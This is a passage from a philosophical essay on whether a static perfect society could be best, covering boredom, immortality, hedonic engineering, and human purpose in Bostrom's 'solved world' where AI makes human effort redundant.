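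The argument bears most directly on premise 4. If people stay creative, they will soon want something their perfect society doesn't provide, and they won't be able to keep that society as it is. Rulers might prevent this by force or education. This would preserve a stable order, but Kolakowski would deny that it was the best one, so premise 3 would fail instead.

A defender of World S should reply that its people can have all the attainable welfare and still wish for more. Some needs also return without growing. People get hungry every evening and can enjoy a good dinner each time. Kolakowski can grant all this and point out that restless people would still write new songs and try new ways of living, even if doing so brought them no extra welfare. Human beings as we know them therefore probably wouldn't leave World S unchanged for ten centuries, but that doesn't make the changed world better.

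His claim about the sources of progress is also open to doubt. A child may invent a song because she is happy, and a mathematician may work on a problem out of curiosity. The claim is false if these don't count as responses to a challenge. If they do, satisfied people can have challenges too, and satisfaction need not lead to stagnation.

The argument assumes that human psychology will stay roughly as it is. Kolakowski recognised this, and called the ideal of identical people self-contradictory provided that people are what they have been throughout known history. If someone could give human desires a natural limit, like those of his wolves, complete and lasting satisfaction would become possible. He describes such a world as the end of the human race as we know and define it. Most of us probably share his horror, but his definition of humanity doesn't explain why the change would be bad.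 To explain that, he needs to show that creativity and variety are worth having even for people who would not miss them.

Kolakowski did not want people to abandon utopias. He observed that opponents of reform had for centuries used the evil in human nature as a reason to tolerate injustice and resist democracy. He also thought that a culture of unchallenged scepticism would stagnate as surely as a perfect society would. He therefore treated universal fraternity as what Immanuel Kant called a regulative idea, a goal that gives people a direction although they can never reach it. He compared the resulting movement to asymptotic growth, in which a curve keeps approaching a line without touching it. The society that climbed through 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 towards 1 moved in this way. Kolakowski gives a reason to think that people will keep climbing, but no reason to think that the value of their societies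 follows such a curve.

Popper would have distrusted a distant ideal as a guide. He warned that when an ideal is very distant, it may be hard to tell whether a step leads towards it or away from it. This is a strong objection to anyone who asks for great sacrifices now in return for harmony in a thousand years, but a weaker one to Kolakowski's modest examples, such as the kibbutzim and some monastic communities, whose members managed to live with little hostility or selfishness. We can recognise that one village has fewer feuds than another without knowing what perfect fraternity would be like.

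## Boredom, and whether to remove it

Kolakowski expected the members of a perfect society to grow restless and start changing it. Boredom, the most familiar kind of restlessness, is an obvious objection to World S, though the score of 100 a century already takes into account any boredom that people there feel. If they would find a thousand years of the same songs unbearable, they could not go on scoring 100. Premise 4 of the case for a stable optimum, that people can keep the best state, would then be false. Engineers might make the premise true by changing people so that they never got bored, but we would then have to ask whether the change had taken anything from them that the score leaves out.

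### Being bored by something and being bored by everything

Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli (2022) point out in *Same Same but Different* that laypeople and researchers alike struggle to say what boredom is, though nearly everyone has felt it. In *The Unengaged Mind*, the psychologist John Eastwood and colleagues (2012) gave a widely used definition of boredom as the unpleasant experience of wanting to do something satisfying and being unable to. The wanting is essential, which is why a man dozing on a beach isn't bored but a proofreader with a full day's work may be very bored.

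Situational boredom has a particular cause and usually ends when the cause does. A passenger whose flight is delayed, for example, is bored until boarding starts. Habitual boredom is a lasting lack of interest in nearly everything, so a passenger who suffers from it will still be bored on the plane and on holiday afterwards. Repetition easily causes situational boredom, but it is much less clear that enough repetition must cause habitual boredom, as the best-known philosophical argument about boredom requires.

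### A woman aged 342

Bernard Williams gave that argument in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman whose father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, gave her an elixir that kept her at the age of 42. Three hundred years later, everything bores her, and she says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

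Williams thought something like this would happen to any human being who lived long enough. He distinguished conditional desires, which depend on the assumption that one will go on living, from categorical desires, which give one a reason to go on living. A woman who wants to see a dentist on Thursday wants this only if she will be alive then. But she may also want to finish a novel or see her daughter grow up, and such a desire gives her a reason to be alive on Thursday. It can settle the question of whether to go on, or keep it from arising. EM still has conditional desires, since she would presumably rather be warm than cold, but she has run out of categorical ones.

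Williams holds that an endless life can appeal to me only if the person living it is really me and the life suits the aims I have. He argues that if my character stays the same, only so many things can interest me, and I will eventually have done them all. If my character keeps changing, the later person may have plenty to do, but it is doubtful whether I have any reason to want that person's life, or even whether that person is me.

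The first half of the dilemma assumes that EM has a finite supply of interesting days. Suppose that 5,000 kinds of activity suit her character and that each can hold her interest for 200 days. She then has a million interesting days, or about 2,700 years. These figures are invented, but an endless life would outlast any finite supply, while a merely long life might end before the supply ran out. If World S offered her all 5,000 activities, EM could live through its ten centuries and still have most of her interesting days left. To reject the argument even for an endless life, one has to say either that the number of suitable activities has no limit or that some activities can interest the same person any number of times.

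EM's boredom is also a weak objection to World S in particular, because she did not spend her 300 years in a static society. She lived through the scientific revolution, the invention of the railway and most of the history of opera, which was her own profession, and was still bored. Williams attributes this to the limits of her character, not to a lack of new things in the world. If he is right, someone who lived for ever in World O would be bored too, and World S could avoid the problem if its people lived for only eighty years. If Broome's two countries are a good guide, longer lives are better and shortening them would be a loss, but people in both worlds would have to accept that loss to avoid boredom.

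### Becoming someone else

A changing character looks like the easier half of the dilemma to accept, because people already change a great deal as they grow up and are not wronged by it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) argues that toddlers have a reason to live on into adulthood even though they will lose nearly all their current desires.

Williams could answer that a woman of 42, unlike a toddler, has a formed character to lose, and she may feel no interest in a being two thousand years away who shares none of her loyalties. But she needs only a reason to go on to the next stage of her life, and she can have one without wanting that distant life now. A cellist of 40 may be glad to think that at 60 she will care more about her garden, and at 60 she may look forward to whatever comes after gardening. If she welcomes the next stage each time, she never has a reason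 to stop, even though at 40 she cares nothing for the person she would be in two thousand years. She therefore need not follow EM in refusing the next dose, though this doesn't make endless life something to want as a whole, which is what Williams denied.

Williams raised a different doubt about identity, concerning people who hope to spend eternity in intellectual inquiry. He suggested that anyone completely absorbed in it loses himself, and so could hope only that the thinking continues, not that he does. The philosopher John Martin Fischer (2016), in *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*, the Polish translation of an essay first published in 1994, thinks this confuses what an experience is about with whose experience it is. A mathematician deep in a proof is thinking about numbers rather than herself, but the thoughts are still hers, and she can look forward to having more of them.

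### Pleasures that come back

Fischer mainly disputes the claim that a constant character leads to boredom. Williams asked for a state or activity that would be absorbing at every moment of eternity, as if an endless life had to consist of one thing. Any activity would become boring if a person did nothing else, but an immortal could mix friendship, study, music and exercise, as mortals do. Fischer also sees no reason to require every moment of an endless life to be absorbing, since we think an ordinary life well worth living even with dull weeks and some pain. In The Philosophers' Magazine he adds that boredom is a normal part of life and that people recover from it.

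Fischer also distinguishes three things a person might mean by calling chess "endlessly fascinating". She might mean that chess reliably interests her whenever she plays, or that a game is full of interesting moments. She would hardly ever mean that she could play forever without stopping and always be fascinated. Williams seems to require something like this third kind of fascination, but Fischer doubts that a good endless life needs it.

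Fischer's best-known distinction is between self-exhausting and repeatable pleasures. Suppose a man who is afraid of heights climbs Mount Whitney to prove to himself that he can. He is proud and deeply satisfied, and has no wish to climb it or any other mountain again. His pleasure is self-exhausting, as it is with many victories and prizes. The climb was complete, though not in the sense in which seeing is complete for Aristotle. Food, wine, sex and music give repeatable pleasures, since a person can be fully satisfied by a meal tonight and want another next week. Fischer suspects that people who find immortality tedious are thinking mainly of self-exhausting pleasures.

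Repeatable pleasures need to be spaced out. Big Questions Online's *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (2014) grants that reading or writing becomes boring without a break, but suggests that a person could still find writing novels challenging after a billion years. Repetition alone doesn't make a pleasure stale. The philosopher Corliss Lamont remarked that he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it.

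Water is a weak example against Williams, though, because the desire for it seems conditional. Lamont was glad of a drink if he was going to be alive and thirsty, but few people want to stay alive so that they can drink water. A life with only pleasures of that sort might never be boring in the situational sense and still give EM no reason to prolong it. Fischer's case is stronger for music and friendship, which some people do live for. The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that even these would last. He thinks that after a million years a mathematician might meet an unsolved problem and not care, because she had already done so much mathematics. Giving her more problems wouldn't relieve that boredom.

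Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, use the difference between situational and habitual boredom to resist this kind of prediction. Williams's argument requires habitual boredom, which spreads through a whole life, to be unavoidable. They draw on psychological research into how boredom arises to deny that repetition makes it inevitable. A pianist who plays a sonata too often may get sick of it, but it doesn't follow that she will get sick of every other piece in turn. She might also want to play the sonata again after ten years away from it.

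The philosopher Jeremy Wisnewski relies on recoveries like hers. He argues that even if an immortal sometimes ran out of categorical desires, some would revive, so the empty stretches wouldn't make the whole life meaningless. Burley (2008), in *Immortality and boredom*, defends Williams against him and disputes what Wisnewski's thought experiments show. Waiting for desires to revive is also a practical difficulty, because EM had no categorical desires left and so had no reason to sit through an empty century in the hope that they would return. She could want to wait only if she still cared about getting her interests back, and someone who cares about that has not lost every categorical desire.

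In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, August Gorman considers three ways to avoid endless boredom. A person might find infinitely many projects that suit her, find a single project that stays interesting for ever, or return to old projects after forgetting them. All three are possible in theory, but each depends on psychological traits that people can't yet check for in themselves. For the same reason, an earlier article by Gorman defends a weaker thesis than Williams's: some unusual people might enjoy living for ever, but no one has good reason to bet on being one of them.

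That verdict on Williams seems about right. He doesn't prove that an endless life must eventually bore everyone, whatever their character, and his opponents can't point to anyone who has tried one. The weaker thesis matters less for choosing between worlds than for choosing about one's own life, because the choice to become immortal can be reversible. A society that let its members stop taking the elixir would lose little by letting them find out whether they got bored.

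### What studies of ordinary lives can show

Psychologists have measured how pleasures fade, though over much shorter periods. Hedonic adaptation is the tendency for a good or bad change to affect people's happiness less as they get used to it. It differs from boredom, because a family may stop noticing its new kitchen without being bored by it.

Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed three groups for their famous early study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978): 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois state lottery, 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people whom accidents had left paralysed. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the winners took less pleasure in everyday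 activities such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke, which they rated at 3.33 against the comparison group's 3.82.

The accident victims had not got used to paralysis. They rated their happiness at 2.96, well below the others, yet popular accounts often cite the study as proof that people get used to anything. The researchers also interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe anyone's happiness rising and falling back. The results fit the idea that a great stroke of luck soon becomes normal, but they don't establish it.

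Timothy Wilson and colleagues later left volunteers alone in a room for 15 minutes with only their thoughts and a button that gave them an electric shock (*Just Think*, 2014). They counted only the volunteers who had felt the shock beforehand and had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Twelve of these 18 men and six of these 24 women pressed the button at least once. Some may have been curious rather than bored, but the result suggests that many people would rather have something mildly painful happen than nothing at all.

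Neither study covers a life anywhere near as long as EM's, and no study of ordinary lives could. Suppose a symphony gives a listener 10 units of pleasure when it is fresh, and she hears it once a year. Her interest recovers between performances, except that each hearing permanently removes 0.02 units. After 60 years she still gets 8.8 units and would sincerely describe the pleasure as repeatable. After 500 years she gets nothing. Another listener's pleasure might decline in the same way for 60 years and then stay at 8.8 for ever. A psychologist who followed both women from youth to old age would see no difference between them, even though the first would be like EM by the time she was 520 and the second would prove Fischer right.

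### Pearce's gradients and Huxley's warning

If pleasures do wear out, we might try to change people instead of supplying new pleasures. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposes using genetic engineering and other biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, and he expects boredom and other unpleasant states to disappear with it. People would live on "gradients of bliss", so that some experiences would still feel better than others, but even the worst would feel wonderful by our standards.

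Suppose that our experiences now run from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral, and that those of Pearce's people might run from 90 to 100. A dull lecture would give them 90 and a brilliant one 100, so they would still have a reason to leave the dull one. They would respond to their surroundings much as we do, without ever feeling bad. Pearce has noticed that a feeling can guide us by being worse than another, even if it isn't unpleasant in itself.

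The usual warning against such plans is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). Its World State breeds people in bottles for their place in a caste system, teaches them slogans in their sleep and gives them a drug called soma whenever they feel low. Hardly anyone is unhappy for long. Mustapha Mond, one of the state's ten controllers, explains that nobody could write *Othello* any more, because there can be no tragedies without social instability. He also suppresses scientific work that might unsettle people. The state has made itself into something like World S, partly by making sure its citizens don't want anything it can't supply.

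Pearce answered Huxley in an essay subtitled *A Defence of Paradise-Engineering*. He objects that Huxley describes a shallow, drugged contentment and then invites readers to reject happiness itself, when better engineering could give people deeper feelings and stronger motivation than they have today. This is a fair criticism of the novel as an argument, because readers recoil from the castes and censorship as well as the contentment, and a world with gradients of bliss could exist without castes or censorship.

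Huxley's Helmholtz Watson is harder to dismiss. He is handsome, popular and very good at his job, which is writing slogans for the state. He is dissatisfied because he feels able to write something important but has nothing important to write about. When Mond exiles him to an island, he asks for one with a bad climate because he thinks storms would improve his writing. Pearce's biotechnology might give Watson a subject and the energy to pursue it, or it might just make him love writing slogans. Both treatments would cure his dissatisfaction. We can't choose between them by the size of the gradients, so we need some idea of which repetitions people ought to find boring.

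### Repetition at different levels

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, begins his online essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) with repetitions that nobody should mind. We breathe the same way for decades, and the laws of physics are the same every day. These low-level processes support everything else and offer almost no room for variation. He also wants our most general habits and values to stay the same, such as changing our beliefs in response to evidence or caring about minds that can feel. It would be absurd for a physicist in the middle of a great discovery to get bored of relying on evidence and start believing whatever she reads online.

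Yudkowsky thinks we should seek novelty in the activities between these levels. Roughly, he counts an activity as novel if it offers something to learn that a person's earlier insights don't cover. Playing one level of a video game over and over is repetitive, even if the colours change slightly each time. A chess player who meets new opponents and invents new strategies is doing something new in each game. Yudkowsky then imagines that the player is a machine that becomes able to see its own program, and sees the same routine sorting the same kind of list at every move. He admits to a small fear that a complete understanding of intelligence would make all thinking look just as repetitive. He proposes excluding such routines from boredom, as we already exclude breathing.

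Yudkowsky has no objection to World S keeping its deepest values fixed for ten centuries, but he would object to its fixed arts and knowledge. These belong to the proposal's middle level, and an old citizen would eventually have nothing more to learn from them.

Yudkowsky does not think that every rational agent would object to endless repetition. His example is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would spend some time looking for better methods, because they would let it make more paperclips. As the search yielded less, it would search less, and eventually it would repeat the best method it had found forever. Evolution may have given our ancestors boredom to make them explore, but Yudkowsky holds that we now value a steady supply of new things for its own sake. Without that preference, he suggests, a civilisation might spend all its time on the most exciting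 level of the most exciting game it had ever found, much like the single replayed experience in his essay *Value Is Fragile*.

Yudkowsky's argument goes beyond the instrumental case for experiment that Popper's followers could make, since that case gives the people of World S no reason to go on exploring. But he is describing what he takes human values to be. The economist Robin Hanson replied to the essay that many people seem happy to win in the same way year after year, and that they want new cars and promotions for status rather than to learn anything. Another commenter pointed out that some players enjoy the same racing game thousands of times. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that the players notice finer details each time, or that their friends make every race different. If watching the same film for the fiftieth time also counts as novelty because the viewer notices something in the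 background, then hardly any human activity is repetitive, and the people of World S may have all the novelty they need.

The boundaries between levels are also less clear than the examples suggest. Marriage is neither a low-level process like breathing nor as general as responding to evidence, yet many couples hope never to get bored with each other. We could call faithfulness a high-level value and each dinner together a middle-level activity, which seems sensible, but then we are sorting activities by which ones we already think people should tire of. Yudkowsky's levels describe a common pattern in what we value well, but they don't explain why someone who lacked that pattern would be worse off.

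### The same afternoon for ever

Imagine a woman called Ruth who has had engineers edit her brain so that she can enjoy the same afternoon for ever. Each day she swims across a lake, eats plums on the bank and plays a Schubert sonata. She enjoys the ten-thousandth afternoon as much as the first. She isn't in pain, no one deceives her, and she remembers every earlier afternoon.

Ruth remembers her past, unlike the fish in Eric Schwitzgebel's *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014). In the story, a man explains that ornamental carp never get bored, because they forget everything after thirty seconds and greet a companion of a hundred years as a stranger. But someone who forgets her friends every thirty seconds has lost those friendships, even if she is never bored. Because Ruth keeps her memory, her case lets us consider boredom separately from amnesia.

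On a hedonist theory, Ruth's welfare is as high as the afternoon is pleasant. On a desire theory, it is also high if she now wants to have the afternoon again. On an objective list theory that includes discovery or achievement, it is lower, because she discovers nothing after the first day. Whether the edit has harmed Ruth therefore depends partly on which theory of welfare is right, and boredom can't settle that. But we can ask what boredom did for her before the engineers removed it.

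Boredom may have done nothing for Ruth except make her uncomfortable. We don't admire seasickness or think that people who never suffer from it are missing something. If boredom is like that, the engineers have helped Ruth by removing it. But some discomforts are useful. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and they injure themselves badly because nothing makes them take a hand off a hot stove. Ruth might likewise stay at the lake while her talents wasted and her friends drifted away. Pearce can reply that she could be guided just as well by gradients, or differences in how much pleasure she feels. If her pleasure fell from 100 to 95 as the afternoon became familiar, and a new sonata offered 99, she would switch to the new sonata. She would keep the useful part of boredom and lose only the misery. That is a good reply, but it applies to a different edit from the one Ruth has had. Her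 pleasure stays at 100 every afternoon, so nothing ever prompts her to leave.

Perhaps boredom is a signal that something of value has run out. It may often show us that we have stopped learning or that our work has become pointless, as it did for Helmholtz Watson, and someone who can't feel it would miss such things. Post45's *Bored As Hell* quotes the philosopher Martin Hägglund, who makes the stronger claim that without the possibility of boredom we would have no reason to change our lives. That goes too far, since people also change their lives out of love, guilt or curiosity.

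Signals can be wrong, however. A teenager's boredom in front of a Rembrandt doesn't make the painting any worse. Someone who is habitually bored gets the signal everywhere, and we would normally tell him to see a doctor, not conclude that the world has no value left. A gambler who can sit happily at a slot machine for nine hours may get no signal when he needs one. A signal is also worth having only for the information it gives. In World S, boredom that drove people to change their society would be a false alarm unless novelty had value of its own. But real people who switched off boredom too early would lose one way of finding out that they had not yet reached the best state.

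A third view is that boredom is part of good character, because a good person takes as much interest in a thing as it deserves. We would think less of a widow who took a pill to avoid grieving for her husband, even if the pill was entirely good for her health, because grief is part of appreciating what she lost. Similarly, someone who could listen with delight for a year to a politician repeating one slogan would seem not to notice how little it contained. On this view, Ruth's contentment is a fault, even though it never hurts her.

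But patience is part of good character too. We admire a nun who says the same prayers every morning with full attention, and an old man who takes the same walk every evening and still looks at the trees, and we don't wish they were more easily bored. The lake and the Schubert deserve Ruth's attention on the ten-thousandth day as much as they did on the first, so she isn't wrong to enjoy them. Her fault, if she has one, is in what she ignores. If her sister fell ill and Ruth went swimming as usual, the edit would have damaged her character. The engineers could avoid that by making her able both to enjoy the afternoon every time and to leave it when someone needed her. She would then be more like the nun than the listener, and it would be hard to say what vice she had.

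Williams's dilemma gives Ruth a different reason to hesitate before the operation. Suppose that at 42 she is halfway through writing a string quartet and wants very much to finish it. After the operation she will be content without the quartet, but she has to decide beforehand, when she wants to finish it and doesn't want the contentment. Williams thought anyone facing a complete change of character would be in this position, and Ruth can reasonably refuse. A child born in World S with Ruth's temperament would not have this reason to refuse, because the child would have no unfinished quartet and no earlier self to disappoint.

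## Purpose in a world with no problems left

Ruth's engineers have made sure she never gets bored, but they haven't given her anything to do that matters. Boredom is about how an activity feels, while purpose depends on what the activity is for. A nurse who watches a monitor through a quiet night may be very bored, although a patient's life depends on her. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), by contrast, a character named Peer rewires his brain so that he loves carving chair legs, and he still loves it after carving hundreds of thousands that nobody needs. According to the writer Calum Chace, Bostrom uses Peer to show that people could abolish boredom without abolishing boringness.

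In *The path to utopia*, a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg (2024), Bostrom described a purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on several abilities. People could run out of purposes because they had achieved all their aims, or because something else could achieve those aims for them with less trouble. Bostrom worries mainly about the second possibility, but people have worried about the first for much longer.

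### Getting what one wanted

From the age of fifteen, John Stuart Mill wanted to reform the world, and he expected to be happy to the extent that he succeeded. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes he hoped for happened at that instant. He had to answer no, and he recalls in his *Autobiography* that he then seemed to have nothing left to live for.

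Mill's answer may not show that purposes sustain us only until we fulfill them. He writes that he was already in a dull state of nerves in which nothing pleased him, and someone in that state might say no to anything. He went on to ask whether, if reformers made everyone free and comfortable, pleasures that had relied on struggle and hardship would stop being pleasures. That more general question doesn't depend on his mood. He began reading Wordsworth in 1828 and came to believe from his poems that people could take lasting pleasure in natural beauty and quiet reflection without struggling for anything. Mill had therefore found something to live for besides reform, though he soon had more reforms to pursue.

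In *What Makes a Life Significant?*, the psychologist William James described visiting Chautauqua, a lakeside summer resort in New York State with lectures, concerts and sports, and no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. He went for a day and stayed for a week. When he left, he surprised himself by exclaiming "Ouf! What a relief!" and wishing for something savage. He decided he had missed seeing people struggle with a real chance of failure. Then, from a train, he saw a workman high on scaffolding and realised that ordinary labourers showed courage in such struggles every day.

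James thought a significant life combines an ideal with the courage and endurance to pursue it, and that the ideal has to be new, at least to the person who holds it. A labourer who puts up with danger only to earn his next meal seemed to him to lack something too. This view is more persuasive than his relief at leaving, which was partly a spectator's taste for other people's danger. He would presumably have wanted the workman to be safer if the man had been his brother.

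George Orwell observed in *Can Socialists Be Happy?* (1943) that writers rarely manage to describe lasting happiness. He thought Dickens's Cratchit family are convincingly happy at Christmas because they are poor for the rest of the year, but he found Wells's utopias and most Christian descriptions of heaven unappealing. He compared people who invent utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. Orwell concluded that socialists should aim at human brotherhood and not try to work out the details of a perfect society.

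Bostrom similarly told Greenberg that a world like ours without childhood leukaemia is plainly better, but that if we keep adding improvements, we eventually imagine a world that no longer attracts us. He suggests that this happens because our aims come from our present circumstances, so a very different life seems like somebody else's. If he is right, our lack of enthusiasm is poor evidence about how good that life would be for the people living it. Orwell's point about contrast is harder to dismiss, but people can have contrast without poverty, since someone who has never missed a meal can still come home hungry from a walk and enjoy dinner.

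### Why human effort might become redundant

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligent AI safely, govern it well and use it to reach technological maturity, when their control over nature is close to the maximum possible. They would then live in what he calls a solved world, where all practical problems have been dealt with and nobody's effort is needed any more. He also describes a "plastic" world, like the one Peer lives in, where people can reshape anything they like, including their own bodies and minds.

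Most discussions of automation are about jobs. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy", and according to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, he thinks a society could cope with it by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. So far, people have kept working because they want more. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that we would hardly need to work by now, but Bostrom estimates that we work only about a quarter less, and we have spent most of the gain on extra consumption. Some of it goes on positional goods, which people value for having more or better than others do. Two billionaires can't both own the world's longest yacht, for example. Bostrom argues that jobs could still disappear, because wanting a longer yacht gives someone a reason to work only if the work will help to get it, and nobody will pay him for his labour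 if machines can do everything more cheaply.

A few jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. In an interview with Johnathan Bi (*Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, 2025), Bostrom mentions priests and politicians.

"Deep redundancy" goes further because it also affects leisure, much of which is useful to us. A man who runs every morning to stay fit would have less reason to run if tiny machines could condition his muscles while he slept. A student of Portuguese would have less reason to study if a machine could put the language straight into her brain. That would be extremely difficult, since the machine would have to read a vast number of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode and alter them without changing her personality, and Bostrom thinks it would take a mature superintelligence. He even argues that parents might slightly harm their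 children by looking after them themselves if a machine could do it better.

Bostrom compares our practical needs to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds the soft parts together. We get up because we have to earn the rent, and we brush our teeth so they don't decay. He fears that without such needs we might turn into contented blobs.

### Five defences on one mountain

Anthony Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against this. Suppose a woman called Nadia wants to climb a mountain that her late father used to climb, but she lives in a solved world, where a machine could put her on the summit in a second.

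Pleasure is the simplest defence. The machine could give Nadia all the joy of reaching the top while she sat in an armchair, though she would not be enjoying the mountain itself. Bostrom thinks people sneer at such pleasure too quickly because it reminds them of drug addicts, and he suspects that pleasure may turn out to be the most important good.

The second defence is what Bostrom calls the texture of experience. People can take pleasure in beauty, in understanding something or in admiring goodness, and machines could sharpen their minds for it. Nadia might stand on the summit and see from the folds in the rock how the range had risen. Her pleasure would be in something worth enjoying, though so far she would only have looked at it.

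She could also walk up because she likes moving over rock. If the movement is good in itself, the machine can't do it for her, any more than it can listen to music for her. This gives her something to do, but no particular reason to reach the top.

Nadia can get a purpose by adopting an artificial one, which is Bostrom's fourth defence. She decides to reach the summit using only her own limbs and an ordinary rope. Bostrom's example is golf, where a player could carry the ball to each hole but has made using a club part of the goal. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, points out that a helicopter can already take people up Everest, but climbers still don't think that counts. Nadia now has something to plan for, get better at and perhaps fail at, though the purpose depends entirely on her own decision.

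The fifth defence, social and cultural ties, makes Nadia needed again, at least by a few people. Her father's friends climb the mountain every year in his memory and want her to come with them, so she can't send a robot instead. Bostrom argues that someone has a real purpose she can't delegate if she cares about another person's wishes and that person wants her to do something herself. Many traditions work this way, since people don't keep up a ritual by having robots perform it. Greenberg adds that a wedding speech written by an AI would disappoint the couple, even if it was very good.

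Bostrom also expects people in a solved world to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars hidden by daylight, because urgent needs such as preventing pain rightly take up most of our attention now.

The fifth defence matters most, because the other four leave Nadia with nothing to do for anyone else. Alexander finds part of it gimmicky. One person could promise to be sad unless another climbed Everest, which would give the climber a real chance to make a difference. Suppose that a failed climb would lower the friend's welfare by 10 units, and that the climber fails one time in five. The friend then loses 2 units on average to give the climber a purpose, and may think that worthwhile. But in a plastic world somebody could edit the sadness away, so the two would also have to agree not to do that, and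 the arrangement would start to look like another game.

Nadia's case is better because her father's friends miss him and are fond of her, so they didn't invent their wish to keep her busy. Most of us already have such ties, and Bostrom told Bi that relationships are one of the more plausible places to find purpose after technological maturity. If a robot secretly replaced a father and did his job better, his child might gain in some respects but would still lose a relationship with a particular person. But Bostrom does not assume that people will always prefer human company, and a generation that grew up with very charming AI companions might have fewer such ties.

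### Suits and the games of utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits examined artificial purposes much earlier, in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His fuller definition has four parts, all of which Nadia's climb can satisfy. She has a goal, being at the top, that we can describe without mentioning any game. She may use only certain means. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as helicopters. And she accepts the rules because they make the climb possible. If she went on foot only because she couldn't get a helicopter, she would not be playing a game.

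Suits's hero is the idle Grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who refuses to work and dies defending the life of play. He asks his followers to imagine a utopia in which machines respond to people's thoughts and supply whatever they want. Nobody is ill or unhappy, and the machines hold the answer to every scientific question. A man called Striver gets tired of having nothing to do and decides to build a house by hand, although he could have one at once. Another, called Seeker, wants to solve a scientific problem and asks the machines not to tell him the answer. Both choose an inefficient method for the sake of the activity, so by Suits's definition carpentry and science have become games. The Grasshopper concludes that people would have nothing left to do but play games, and that a life spent playing them is the ideal we are working towards.

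That seems to go too far. Talking to a friend isn't an inefficient way of getting anything, and neither is strolling over rocks for pleasure. Bostrom is right to treat such activities separately. But Suits does show how much ordinary work could survive as play. Bostrom suggested something much like Seeker's idea to Bi, that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later, like bottles of rare champagne.

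Games have stakes, but those stakes depend on the player continuing to care. Striver can fail, and he will be bitterly disappointed if his roof falls in after two years' work. But if he lost interest in houses, the fallen roof would do him no harm, because the machines could replace it before it rained. A burning house, by contrast, still matters if the firefighter loses interest in it.

We might try to add stakes by setting aside places where the machines don't help, a suggestion that Bostrom makes only in passing and Alexander likes. A climber who fell there would really die. Alexander then asks what should happen if she falls into a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice. If someone rescues her, her life was never at stake, and if nobody does, people will have let her die to protect the rules of a game. Danger would give her a reason to be careful, but it would not make the summit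 any more worth reaching. James likewise thought that danger alone did not make the labourer's life significant.

Alexander also doubts that sport would stay exciting. If a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift from his genes and training, the contest would hold no surprises. The Economist, in *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, notes that interest in chess has grown since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. This is good evidence that people keep playing when machines play better, but it doesn't fully answer Alexander, because nobody can yet predict the result of every game between two humans. Competitors could agree not to look at the forecast, as Seeker agrees not to look up the answer, and the lifting would still take effort.

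Suits himself was not sure that a life of games would satisfy people. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the people of utopia decide that such a life is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that old scientific problems need solving again, and they ban the machines. In time, everyone comes to believe that the building and research, which are still games, are necessary for survival.

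### Whether appreciation is enough

The people in Suits's vision want their efforts to do some good. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Nobody could meet that condition if human effort were entirely redundant. Bostrom replies that we can also direct ourselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and people in a solved world would have more good things to appreciate and more time to do so. This seems right about virtue, since we don't think less of a lifeguard because nobody needed rescuing. But a lifeguard who has saved a child from drowning has something more to be glad about, which appreciation doesn't replace.

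Bostrom adds that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh them against meaning. As with Berlin's liberty and equality, the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose that a good life today contains 60 units of rich experience and 40 of meaning, while a life in a solved world contains 95 and 10. If the units count equally, life in the solved world is better, by 105 to 100. If meaning counts double, today's life is better, by 140 to 115.

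Other critics doubt that we should care so much about purpose. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* observes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and considers this a stronger reply to the problem than the ones Bostrom develops at length. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom asks what would satisfy people much like himself and hardly mentions honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Hanson expects future cultures to have quite different values. He is probably right, but people alive today may have to make choices that shape those cultures, and they need some idea of what they would be giving up. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis objects that Bostrom leaves out the non-human minds that would probably make up most of such a world. If the machines that did the work were conscious, a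 solved world might contain a great many purposeful non-human lives.

### Standing still and being unneeded

People can be needed or unneeded whether or not their world changes. World S need not have machines that do everything. Its people might bake bread, nurse the sick and mend roofs exactly as their great-grandparents did, and they would still depend on each other's work after centuries without change. In World O, machines might compose all the new music and discover all the new medicines while people just enjoyed the results. Those people would be as unneeded as Peer, even though their world never stopped changing.

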